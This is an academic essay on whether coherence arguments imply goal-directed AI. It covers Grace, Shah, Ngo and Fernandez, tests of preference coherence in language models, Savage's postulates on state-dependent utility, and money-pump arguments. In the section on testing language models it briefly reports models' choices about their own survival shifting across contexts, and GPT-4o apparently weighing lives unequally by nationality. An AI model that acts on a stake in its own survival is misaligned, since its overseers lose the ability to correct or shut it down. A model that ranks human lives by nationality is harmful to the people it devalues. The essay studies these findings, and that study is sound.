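AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists the conditions under which an incoherent agent would reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the problem and alter its own preferences, and it must stand to lose enough to make this worth doing. The prospect of loss must also move it towards coherence. This last condition may not hold, because the agent with the fruit thinks each trade is an improvement and might conclude that losing three pennies is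 good, since it amounts to three improvements in a row. Grace admits in a footnote that an incoherent creature may have no reason, by its own standards, to reform. She also doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. It can't be overwhelming, since people still choose as Allais described after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

In the comments on Grace's essay, Shah said that she had mistaken his target. He thought her argument worked if we assume that an agent cares about fairly simple things, and denied only that we can infer this from the agent's intelligence. Grace then distinguished weakly having goals, where an agent has some drive towards something at least some of the time, from strongly having them, where it pursues results consistently and effectively. She suggested that coherence arguments might push agents from the first to the second. Shah agreed, but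 said he didn't know how strong the push was, and that the weak point in the argument was the step from intelligence to having goals at all. He doubted, for example, that the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

Grace and Shah hardly disagree about what follows from the axioms. Grace's argument is about what happens to agents that already have preferences, and it doesn't specify what those agents prefer.

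### Ngo: what would coherence be in a real agent?

Ngo thinks that Grace has left out something more basic, an account of what preferences are once we stop defining them by behaviour. When she tries to say which internal states count as preferences, she suggests that they tend to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which brings us back to behaviour. Ngo says that he doesn't know what it means to claim that agents with weak goals will become expected utility maximisers, and he doubts that anyone else does, but he doesn't say that the claim is false.

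Ngo compares utility with health points in a computer game. A character dies when its health points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about such games, perhaps that having more points is always better. Real people also die if they suffer too much damage, but it would be odd to conclude that they have health points, or to design an artificial liver by trying to give it as many as possible. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a theorem showing doctors how to use health points to decide which patients to treat first would be a great advance, even if it didn't define damage. Ngo agreed that this could help with such decisions, but he worries about people who reason from utility functions to how a mind works inside, as an engineer might reason from health points to livers.

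An interpretationist can partly answer Ngo by appealing to charity to decide which preferences to ascribe when behaviour alone leaves this open. But Ngo wants an account in terms of how concepts, instincts and desires work together, which charity doesn't provide. And if he is right that we can't say what it is for a real agent to maximise expected utility, then "every agent maximises expected utility" is as unclear as "only goal-directed agents do", unless we mean it in Shah's purely behavioural sense.

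### Fernandez and the appeal to simplicity

Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's argument but thinks it misses a connection between utility maximisation and goal-directedness. We can describe any system as a utility maximiser, but the description isn't always useful. He suggests that a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. It is easier to predict a chess program by asking what would help it win than by working through its code. A very short program that prints "twitch" over and over would predict the twitching robot. A program that modelled the whole world, and then picked whichever action maximised a utility function that rewards the robot's actual twitches, would be much longer and no more accurate.

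This explains why Shah's utility function seems like cheating, since we have to know what the agent will do before we can write the function down. Shah agrees that Fernandez has captured part of what we mean by having a goal, but he thinks the test attributes goals to too many things if it depends on what an observer finds useful. Many of his relatives, for example, predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something. Fernandez also offers a version that depends on the shortest program for predicting a system, which varies by at most a fixed amount however much the observer knows about computers.

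Others appeal directly to simplicity. If a machine contains a utility function, the function must fit in its memory, so it can't list a separate value for every possible history. A table that gave an arbitrary action for every history would be larger than the physical universe. A short utility function that refers to paperclips or money is much more likely to make a machine behave in recognisable ways. Still, simplicity doesn't exclude everything strange. A random number generator attached to a motor is simple, and so is a desire to avoid pain except on Tuesdays. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the shortest interpretation of an agent's behaviour need not be the sensible one.

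Yudkowsky, Grace and Fernandez each make coherence informative by adding an assumption about the agent. Yudkowsky assumes that its makers or its environment reward results, Grace that it has drives that can conflict, and Fernandez that its goal helps us predict it. These assumptions are reasonable for many machines and most animals, but they are claims about what particular agents care about, and someone who denied them all would not have broken an axiom.

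### Testing language models

If Grace is right about the pressure towards coherence, more capable machines might have more coherent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 18 open and 5 proprietary language models. They wrote a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They asked every question in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

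The answers varied, so they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. On this model, the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, for example, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better this formula predicts the answers, the closer the model comes to having a single noisy ranking.

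When Mazeika and colleagues picked three outcomes at random, the largest models' preferences formed a cycle less than 1 per cent of the time. Random answers would form a cycle 25 per cent of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The larger models also valued lotteries at closer to the expected utility of their outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

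Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and this preference doesn't violate the axioms.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models, using religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices set aside for testing, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and topic. They also measured the gap we saw earlier between what models say they prefer and how hard they work. Blind judges chose work done for a preferred outcome over work done for a less preferred one 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. They chose work done after a direct appeal for effort over work done without one 76.8 per cent of the time.

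In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose, which made the stakes slightly more real. The models tended to avoid tedious tasks, and the more capable ones had stronger and more coherent preferences. This agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' finding and is harder to dismiss as mere talk. It also fits Grace's prediction, but it doesn't show that models became more coherent by resolving conflicts between their own drives, since more capable models also make fewer mistakes of other kinds.

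### What the tests may be missing

Forcing a model to choose can create preferences that it would not otherwise report. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes an experiment in which models compared lives in the countries from Mazeika and colleagues' study. The scores were more uniform on a five-point scale that let models say the lives were equally valuable. When the researchers removed the middle option, a hierarchy of countries appeared. Economists also use forced choices with people, and someone who is indifferent should pick each option about half the time, so the format can still be useful. But a model that always answers "A" will also pick each option half the time if the order is swapped. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) warns that when a score is near the middle, researchers need a separate check to tell this habit from real indifference.

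A few cycles might also matter more than one would expect from the 1 per cent figure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open models on four lists of 50 items: jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. Their standard was stricter than the absence of cycles. If a model usually picks x over y and y over z, it should pick x over z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. A model that picks x over y and y over z 90 per cent of the time, but x over z only 60 per cent of the time, has no cycle but fails this test. All seven models failed more often than a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every item would produce, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the questions fixed.

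This doesn't quite refute Mazeika and colleagues, who let some outcomes be noisier than others. If z is much noisier than x and y, a model with a single ranking can fail the stricter test. But uneven noise can't explain stable cycles, and Chawla and colleagues found some. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

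Chawla and colleagues think that a model may contain several consistent rankings and draw on a different one each time. Suppose three rankings are equally likely: x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Two of the three put x above y, two put y above z, and two put z above x, so the combined answers form a cycle although no single ranking does. Votes in an election can produce the same result. For the runaway car, one model's answers fitted a single ranking and another's seemed to need nearly five, although the method becomes less reliable at five. If this explanation is right, a model may be incoherent as a whole while each of its parts is coherent, and it isn't clear whether the axioms should apply to the whole or to the parts. The city populations are a useful control because cities really do have an order by size, so we can't explain inconsistent answers by supposing that the model values the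 cities differently.

Asking for numerical judgments can reveal inconsistencies that simple choices miss. If a woman would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a chair, she should pay $10 to swap the chair for the lamp, provided one purchase doesn't affect what the other is worth to her. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to make judgments like these on a person's behalf and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. They tested how well models represent somebody else's preferences, so their result doesn't directly contradict the studies of what models choose for themselves.

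Choices can also change with the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares more than 1.2 million choices by five models in five contexts in which people might use them. The models' responses to questions with objective answers stayed stable, but their choices about harm, fairness and their own survival shifted substantially. Each model may still have had a single coherent set of preferences throughout, if an outcome includes the job the model was doing at the time. If outcomes leave that out, the model's choices look inconsistent.

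In every such test, the researchers have to decide which of these descriptions to use. Economists can test whether a shopper maximises some utility function by checking her purchases at different prices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that applying this test to language models means treating the prompt as a budget and the text as the goods bought. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) requires a model to give the same utility to different labels for the same alternative, so someone has to decide when two labels refer to the same alternative. Blume and colleagues worry that "rational" could come to mean only agreeing with the experimenter's view of the world.

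We can calculate how much this decision matters. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) sets out a test in which models compare violations of seven moral principles, two at a time, and say which is worse. Seven principles make 21 pairs, so there are about 2.1 million ways to answer if ties are not allowed. Only 5,040 of these fit a ranking. A model that answered at random would have about a one in 400 chance of producing one, so passing is impressive. But if we counted each principle as a different item depending on what it was compared with, as Maurice does with staying at home, all 2.1 million would pass.

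## Does Savage's theory assume anything about what agents value?

To infer people's beliefs from their choices instead of asking them, Savage had to assume something about how they value the prizes. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) imagines a man who has taken a brown egg and a white egg from his icebox. We ask him to pick one, and promise him a dollar if the egg he picks is good. If he picks the brown egg, we conclude that he thinks it more likely to be good than the white one. We also promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. Otherwise a bad egg might leave him without breakfast, which could affect how much he wanted the dollar.

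The inference fails if his choice depends on the size of the prize. If he picked the brown egg for a dollar but the white egg for a penny, we would have to conclude that he thinks each egg more likely to be good than the other. Savage's fourth postulate, P4, rules this out by requiring that an agent who would rather stake one prize on event A than on event B make the same choice with any other prize. Savage admits that a real person might not bother to think carefully about a penny, and deals with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort.

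The third postulate, P3, concerns the ranking of the prizes themselves. Savage ranks two outcomes by comparing constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. P3 requires this ranking to survive any news about the state. An agent that prefers x to y must still prefer x given any event B that it does not regard as virtually impossible, and an agent that is indifferent between them must stay indifferent. ("Given B" has a precise meaning here. We change the two acts so that they agree wherever B is false, and see which one the agent prefers.)

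Both postulates restrict how the value of an outcome can vary with the state, though neither refers to any particular outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms cannot impose such a restriction because their theory has no states.

### The bathing suit and the tennis racket

Savage discusses an apparent counterexample to P3. A woman going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. She prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic would be nowhere near water. If owning the suit and owning the racket are outcomes, her preferences violate P3, even though they are obviously reasonable.

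Savage replies that these are acts, not outcomes. She cares about what happens after the purchase, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach fiddling with a new racket while everyone else swims. News about the location affects her chances of getting the swim, but it doesn't make her enjoy the fiddling more than the swim.

We can use this repair whenever an agent's ranking of outcomes changes with the state. We find the feature of the state that is responsible and include it in the outcomes. Savage puts no limit on what they may contain. They can involve money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others or the will of God. He thinks that if we carry the analysis far enough, P3 will hold. So P3 works less as a claim about what people value than as an instruction to keep adding detail until the value of each outcome stops depending on anything outside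 it. (The same freedom to split outcomes is what threatened to make transitivity empty.)

### An omelette from a rotten egg

Adding detail causes a different problem. We can see it by listing what Savage's cook could do with the sixth egg when five good eggs are already in the bowl.

| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs destroyed |
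| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelette |

None of the six outcomes appears in both columns. Yet Savage's proof requires a constant act for every outcome, an assumption he never lists among his postulates. Gaifman and Liu (2015) point out in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that some act would have to produce a good six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. In the picnic example, some act would have to give the woman a refreshing swim while she sits on the beach with her racket.

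With two states and six outcomes, there are 36 ways to assign an outcome to each state, and Savage's theory requires the cook to rank all of them. Only nine take each state's outcome from that state's column, and none of those nine is constant.

In *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu (2018) object to treating the other 27 as harmless fictions. They grant that the cook can imagine a miraculous omelette, but he also has to take the miracle seriously enough to rank it alongside real possibilities. The theory also uses the miraculous omelette to measure how much he wants an ordinary one, so he has to want them equally. If a miracle in his kitchen would frighten him, we would have to add "without any miracle" to the outcome, and then that outcome couldn't occur in the other state.

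The same problem arises in examples without eggs. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (Schipper, 2016) defines a state as a complete list of what each available action would lead to. Suppose an investor can own a firm or not, and will end up with either $100 or nothing. There are four states, since each action could lead to either result. This gives 16 acts, but only four of them yield, in every state, a result that one of the investor's actions would lead to in that state. An act that yields $100 in every state is not among them, because in one state both actions lead to nothing. An act that always yields nothing is also excluded, because in another state both actions lead to $100.

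Schipper considers three responses. We could leave out the troublesome states, but then we would be assuming the investor gives them no probability. We could keep all the states and allow only the four sensible acts, but then we would have far fewer choices from which to infer beliefs. Or we could let people choose between nonsensical acts, as they sometimes do when they sign self-contradictory contracts, but it is hard to know what we could infer from such a choice.

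### A man whose wife is gravely ill

The game theorist Robert Aumann put a more troubling case to Savage in a letter, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. A man's wife is gravely ill, and he may value money differently if she dies. In Baccelli's version (*Do bets reveal beliefs?*, 2015), she faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon, so she wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, and she asks a decision theorist to find out by offering him bets.

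Baccelli describes four ways in which the husband might react to his wife's death. In each case, winning $x is worth x to him if she lives.

| Husband | Value of $x if she dies | Chance he gives her of surviving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | He violates P4 |
| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | He violates P3 |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | He seems certain that she will live |
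| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | He seems to give her a 2/3 chance |

The cautious husband would take fewer risks without her support. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she will be home within a week and a 50 per cent chance that she will die. If the prize is $100, a bet on her early return is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, and a bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. If the prize is $9, the same bets are worth 0.9 and 1.5. His choice between the bets would therefore suggest that he thinks her early return is more likely than her death when the prize is $100, but less likely when it is $9.

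If she died, the ascetic would give up worldly things and devote himself to prayer, so money would be a burden to him. Before the operation he still wants a dollar, since she will probably live. But a dollar that he gets only if she dies is worth −1/3 to him, and a dollar that he gets only if something impossible happens is worth nothing, so he prefers the second. By Savage's method, we would have to conclude that he thinks the impossible event is more likely than her death.

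Neither man's values are irrational. Baccelli observes that Savage's axiom P4 in effect requires a person to have the same attitude to risk whatever happens, and that rationality does not require this.

Savage dealt with Aumann's case as he had dealt with the picnic, by treating the outcomes as combinations such as "$50 and the operation has failed" rather than sums of money. This removes the violations of P3 and P4, but there must now be a constant act that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even in states where the operation fails. Aumann had seen this difficulty too. In his letter, quoted by Schipper, he mentions acts such as "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise."

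Baccelli adds that if we always redescribe outcomes in this way, nobody can count as having state-dependent utility. But economists who study insurance routinely assume, and often need to say, that people value money differently when they are ill. Savage presented P3 and P4 as conditions that preferences might fail to meet, but this approach would build them into how we list the outcomes.

The other two husbands pose a harder problem for the decision theorist, because they satisfy every postulate. The devastated husband sees no point in winning anything if his wife dies, so he will not pay a penny for a bet on her death. He would behave the same way if he were sure she would live. The downhearted husband values a one-dollar bet on her survival at 0.5 and a one-dollar bet on her death at 0.25. If we assume a dollar is worth the same to him either way, we will infer that he thinks survival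 twice as likely as death. His wife might agree to the operation because she believes that her husband, an expert, gives her a two-in-three chance, when he thinks her chances are even.

### Dollars and yen

The downhearted husband's bets mislead us because he is grieving, but the same problem arises with an ordinary trader. In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane gave an example with three states that differ in how many yen a dollar buys. Suppose a trader values money in proportion to its amount and is indifferent between three bets, each of which pays a dollar in a different state.

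| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yen per dollar | 100 | 125 | 150 |
| Probability if a dollar is worth the same in every state | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability if a yen is worth the same in every state | 0.405 | 0.324 | 0.270 |

If we treat dollars as constant in value, his indifference shows that he thinks the three states equally likely. But he could also describe the same bets in yen. He is indifferent between winning 100 yen in state 1, 125 yen in state 2 and 150 yen in state 3. If we treat yen as constant in value, their probabilities must satisfy

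100p₁ = 125p₂ = 150p₃,

and since they add up to 1, they must be about 0.405, 0.324 and 0.270. He has not changed a single preference. Both accounts satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and both predict every choice that he will make between bets in either currency.

The reason is a simple piece of algebra, which Baccelli (2019) sets out in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. Let p be the probabilities on one account and u the utilities. For any other probabilities q, provided neither p nor q gives any state a probability of zero,

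p(s) · u(x) = q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)]u(x).

An outcome's contribution to an act's expected utility is its utility multiplied by the probability of the state in which it occurs. We can therefore change the probabilities as much as we like if we change the utilities to compensate. In the trader's case, the value of a dollar on the yen account is p/q, which is 0.822 in state 1, 1.028 in state 2 and 1.233 in state 3. This value rises in proportion to the number of yen a dollar buys.

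Savage's theorem yields a single probability function only if we assume that utility is state-independent, meaning that each outcome is worth the same in every state. P3 and P4 require the agent to have preferences that we *can* represent with state-independent utilities, but they don't guarantee that this representation is the true one.

Asking what the trader plans to buy doesn't help either. Even if he lives in Tokyo, prices there could differ between the states, so yen might not be worth the same to him in each. We would need something that he values equally in all three states, and we can't find it just by watching him bet.

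### Can we recover the beliefs?

Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni as saying that the uniqueness of Savage's probabilities depends on "the convention that the utility function be state-independent" and that the axioms don't imply this convention. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* likewise notes that Savage implicitly treats constant acts as acts of constant utility.

Whether this matters depends on what we want from the theory. A constructivist like Dreier can treat probability, like utility, as a convenient summary of preferences and choose whichever currency is easier to work with. But the surgeon's wife wants to know what her husband believes, so she needs the one account that gets his beliefs right.

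She could ask him more questions. Baccelli favours a method due to Karni and David Schmeidler, in which the husband ranks lotteries over combinations such as "$50 and she has survived" and "$50 and she has died". The lotteries have stated chances, so he can set aside his own opinion of his wife's chances. Suppose his answers show that a dollar is worth twice as much to him if she lives. His bets imply that probability times value is twice as great for survival as for death, so we can infer that he thinks the two equally likely. With this method we can also usually distinguish the devastated husband from someone who is certain that his wife will live, although we can't learn how likely the devastated husband thinks her death is.

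However, no bet could reveal these preferences. The husband has to compare a lottery in which his wife has a 90 per cent chance with one in which she has a 20 per cent chance, and nobody can offer him that choice. Like the non-practical preferences in Dreier's test for Maurice, these preferences are no use to someone who thinks only choices are evidence of preference.

The economist Jacques Drèze proposed a way to learn more from choices alone, which works when agents can influence the state. This sounds like a nuisance at first. If we offer an archer $100 for missing a target, he may miss on purpose, so his bets won't tell us how good a shot he is. But suppose he would hit the target 80 per cent of the time if we paid him to hit it, and 10 per cent of the time if we paid him to miss. Suppose too that one account of his choices, on which money is worth the same to him whether he hits or misses,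 gives these probabilities. A rival account would multiply the probability of a hit by some number a and the probability of a miss by some number b, and change the value of money to compensate. The new probabilities must add up to 1 for both bets, so

0.8a + 0.2b = 1 and 0.1a + 0.9b = 1.

The only solution is a = b = 1, which gives back the original account. If the archer had no influence, there would be only one equation, and infinitely many pairs of values for a and b would satisfy it.

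The argument assumes that aiming well takes him no effort and that a rival account can't give money a different value for each bet. Drèze concluded that we can determine the probability of an event only when the agent has some control over that event. This wouldn't help in the case of the surgeon's wife, since her husband can't affect her operation.

Baccelli argues that control is not necessary. A spectator with no influence over the archer might be so unsure of his skill that she thinks the chance of a hit could be anything from 10 to 80 per cent. If she judges every bet by the least favourable figure, she uses 10 per cent when she bets on a hit and 80 per cent when she bets on a miss. This gives the same two equations, so we can identify her beliefs from her choices, again assuming that the value of money doesn't depend on the bet.

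This result is odd, because the spectator violates Savage's axioms. We can sometimes work out the beliefs of people who depart from expected utility theory in this way, but not the beliefs of those who follow it. Whether choices reveal a person's beliefs depends on what those beliefs are, which Baccelli calls "an admission of failure".

### Doing without most constant acts

Gaifman and Liu reduce the theory's reliance on constant acts, such as one that yields a good omelette even if the egg is rotten. They prove that for any problem with finitely many events, acts and outcomes, the theory needs only two constant acts, provided that the agent prefers one to the other.

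Suppose the cook could get either $10 or nothing, both when the sixth egg is good and when it is rotten. We give these prizes utilities of 1 and 0. He thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the egg is good. He likes the offer of a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and nothing if it is rotten as much as a 60 per cent chance of $10. If u is the utility of the omelette, then 0.8u = 0.6, so u = 0.75. We can work this out without asking him to imagine making the omelette with a rotten egg.

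The proof doesn't cover acts with infinitely many possible outcomes, but Gaifman and Liu think a theory of human decisions doesn't need such acts. They also reject the easier solution of replacing every outcome with a sum of money, because Savage's theory was attractive for its ability to evaluate outcomes such as omelettes and swims directly.

Their result greatly reduces what the cook has to imagine, but it doesn't solve the problem of the two currencies. We still have to assume that $10 is worth the same to him whether the egg is good or rotten. If it isn't, we will get his probabilities wrong, and therefore the utility of the omelette too.

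Jeffrey's theory drops constant acts. Its agents rank propositions, such as "I win $50 and she dies", and it doesn't list states and outcomes separately. Nothing in it corresponds to P3, so how much the husband values money can depend to any degree on whether his wife lives.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends Jeffrey's approach on the ground that it requires less of the agent. Savage's agents, unlike Jeffrey's, have to rank acts that they consider impossible, such as deciding by coin toss whether there will be a nuclear attack.

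But Jeffrey's theory doesn't generally reveal people's beliefs either. Suppose the husband gives survival and death equal probability, and values them at 1 and −1, where 0 is the value of not yet knowing. If we multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + 0.2V, where V is its value, and divide its value by the same number, survival has a probability of 0.6 and a value of about 0.83, while death has a probability of 0.4 and a value of −1.25. The new value, V/(1 + 0.2V), rises with V as long as 1 + 0.2V is positive for every proposition, so he ranks the propositions exactly as before. As with the trader, the product of probability and value is unchanged.

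### What this means for neutrality

If outcomes had to be sums of money or things one can buy, P3 and P4 would restrict what people may value. A woman who wants a bathing suit only if there is somewhere to swim would count as irrational, and so would a widower who no longer enjoys his winnings. A defender of content neutrality could not accept this. Savage did not accept it either, and redescribed the outcomes instead.

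If we describe outcomes in full, P3 and P4 don't restrict what the agent values. The husband can prefer "$50 and she has died" to "$50 and she has survived", or the reverse, and swapping outcomes as before turns either preference into the other. Savage requires the description of an outcome to include everything that affects its value.

This demand is harder for some agents to meet than for others. An agent might think that the value of anything depends on everything else in the world, so that even a sip of water is worth more or less to her depending on what is happening on the other side of the globe. To describe an outcome fully, we would have to include the entire state. No outcome could then occur in two states, so we could not find even the two constant prizes that Gaifman and Liu need. Her values would make her beliefs hard to measure with Savage's bets, but they would not make her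 irrational. Her preferences could still be perfectly coherent in Jeffrey's theory.

This suggests that the assumption of constant acts belongs with what Wedgwood calls structure axioms. Like the bound on utility, it is most awkward for a constructivist, who would have to either adopt Jeffrey's theory or say that a woman with such connected concerns has no utility function in Savage's sense.

The convention that utility is state-independent does not forbid any preferences, because the rival accounts describe the same ones. It can, however, misrepresent what an agent values. If we applied it to the downhearted husband, we would say he is optimistic about the operation and would enjoy money just as much without his wife. To correct the mistake, we would need to know more about him than how he bets, and to rely on the sort of assumptions an interpreter makes about what people reasonably believe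 and want.

Savage does make one assumption about value that redescription can't remove, which is his fifth postulate, P5. It requires the agent to prefer at least one outcome to another. Someone who doesn't care what happens violates P5 but satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, since we can give every outcome the same utility. Savage excluded such people because he found them too uninteresting to study, not because he thought them irrational. We also couldn't learn anything about their beliefs, since they would be indifferent between all bets.

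## Do money-pump arguments presuppose particular ends?

Savage's theorem, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, shows what follows if an agent satisfies the axioms, but not why an agent should satisfy them. To show why, many philosophers have used money pumps to argue that breaking an axiom is irrational if doing so can lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. This argument would be less neutral than the axioms it supports if it worked only against agents who want certain things, or if it needed a premise about what agents may want.

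### The dean's offers

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an example from 1955. A philosopher is comparing a full professorship at $5,000 a year, an associate professorship at $5,500, and an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate professorship to the assistant one, because each time the higher rank is worth a small pay cut. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because an extra $1,000 is a lot of money.

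The dean knows all this and can treat her the way the fruit trader treated its customer. He charges her $20 a swap to move from full professor to assistant professor, then to associate professor, then back to full professor, which leaves her $60 poorer.

She falls for this because she considers each offer by itself. Suppose instead that the dean announces all three swaps in advance and promises to stop as soon as she refuses one. She can now use backward induction, which means reasoning from the last choice to the first. If she ever became an associate professor, she would pay to return to the full professorship. Moving from assistant to associate professor would therefore leave her a full professor with $60 less than she started with, and she prefers to stay an assistant professor. So she makes one swap and stops, having spent $20 on a job she prefers to the one she gave up.

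Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found that this kind of foresight doesn't make cyclic preferences safe if the dean is persistent, though many philosophers had thought for some years that it did. Suppose he will make exactly three offers, repeating any that she refuses. Her final job then depends only on how many she accepts. One swap makes her an assistant professor, two make her an associate professor, and three return her to the full professorship. She will accept the last offer, whatever it is, because she prefers the job it brings and no more offers follow. She can foresee this when she considers the second offer, so she knows that accepting it will take her one step further round the cycle than refusing, to a job she prefers. The same reasoning applies to the first offer, so she accepts all three and loses $60.

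This reasoning requires her to be sure that she will choose rationally later, even after she has chosen irrationally. Suppose she has refused twice, though by backward induction she should have accepted both times. Dougherty points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that two mistakes in a row might make her doubt that she would choose rationally the third time.

Dougherty avoids the need for trust by having the agent start with every good in her cycle. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate. A seller offers her a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and some money, a pint of chocolate for a pint of strawberry, and a pint of vanilla for a pint of chocolate. She prefers to make each trade whether or not she makes the others, so she makes all three and still has one pint of each flavour,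 but less money. The argument assumes that her preferences among flavours don't depend on how much ice cream she has. It doesn't work against someone whose preferences stop being cyclic once she owns two pints, and Dougherty knows of no way to extend it to her.

### Paying the dean to go away

Gustafsson uses another arrangement, the Upfront Money Pump, which he first published with Rabinowicz in 2020. It works for cycles of any kind and requires much less trust. The philosopher again starts with the full professorship. The dean will make up to three offers, in the order shown, and will stop as soon as the philosopher accepts one.

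| The dean's offer | If she accepts | Where refusing would lead |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $20 to hear no more offers | Full professor, $20 poorer | Associate professor |
| Become an associate professor | Associate professor | Assistant professor |
| Become an assistant professor | Assistant professor | Full professor |

We can fill in the last column from the bottom. If she reached the final offer, she would accept it, because she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. So when the dean offers her the associate professorship, she is choosing between that and the assistant professorship, and she takes the associate one. When he asks for $20 to go away, she is choosing between a full professorship with $20 less and an associate professorship. She prefers the full professorship even at that price, so she pays. Yet if she had refused all three offers, she would have kept the full professorship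 and the $20.

The argument doesn't require her to trust herself after making a mistake. Suppose she could reach the offer of the assistant professorship without having chosen irrationally. She could then count on herself to accept it, so turning down the associate professorship would have been irrational, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning, one step earlier, shows that refusing to pay the $20 is irrational. By adding more offers at the start, Gustafsson can make her pay over a million dollars, if a little extra money never changes her preferences.

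### What the agent has to care about

Money-pump arguments don't depend on the agent wanting money. Gustafsson says that freely losing money isn't irrational if you don't prefer having more of it. He needs a souring, an outcome just like another except that it is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, suggests that an exploiter could ask for a lap in a human-sized hamster wheel or a secret recipe. If the paperclip machine had cyclic preferences among three sites for its factory, we could charge it paperclips to switch between them.

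The agent also has to be willing to give something up to get what it prefers. Gustafsson assumes that if a rational agent prefers one thing to another, it still prefers some souring (a slightly worse version) of the first to the second. Without this premise, the philosopher could escape by preferring never to give anything up. To apply the premise to agents that care only about things that come in whole units, Gustafsson uses a small chance of losing a unit. This is needed because the machine might prefer one site to another by less than a paperclip.

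Even so, an agent might care only about which of three flags flies over a building, and prefer red to white, white to blue and blue to red. No red flag is worse than another in any respect this agent cares about, so red has no souring and we can't charge the agent for anything. The pump therefore works only if the agent cares about at least one thing besides which option in the cycle it has, though it doesn't matter what that is.

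Two further premises connect the loss with irrationality. Under what Gustafsson calls the Principle of Unexploitability, an agent who knows what offers are coming, and could keep something for free by declining them all, is irrational to follow a plan that leaves it with a souring of that thing. Under the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, a combination of preferences is irrational in every situation if it would force an agent to be irrational in even one possible situation. The thought is that rationality can't depend on luck. It makes no difference that hardly anyone meets such a dean, or that cyclic preferences might benefit a person on the whole.

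Gustafsson also assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still open, not on what the agent has already turned down. The agent's preferences must stay the same throughout, unlike those of the man who paid twice to reschedule his operation, so the dean doesn't profit from a change of mind.

None of this favours professorships over paperclips, or pleasure over pain. So far the argument seems as neutral as the axioms.

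### Minding what one could have had

Suppose the philosopher hates paying for what is already hers. She still prefers a full professorship with $20 less to an associate professorship, other things being equal. But she prefers the associate professorship to "a full professorship with $20 less, when I could have kept the $20". She therefore refuses to pay the dean, takes the associate professorship, and loses no money. The pump no longer works, even though her preferences among the three jobs still form a cycle.

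Gustafsson replies that splitting outcomes like this without limit brings back the emptiness problem. He therefore adopts a variant of Broome's principle of individuation, which treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that rationality requires indifference here because the lost chance to have something for free is a sunk cost. Like the price of a cinema ticket for a film you aren't enjoying, it shouldn't affect what you do next.

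When the dean makes his first offer, however, nothing is sunk yet, because the philosopher can still refuse every offer. Gustafsson answers that the philosopher can already predict she won't. Given her other preferences, refusing to pay will leave her with the associate professorship, so she should regard the free full professorship as lost.

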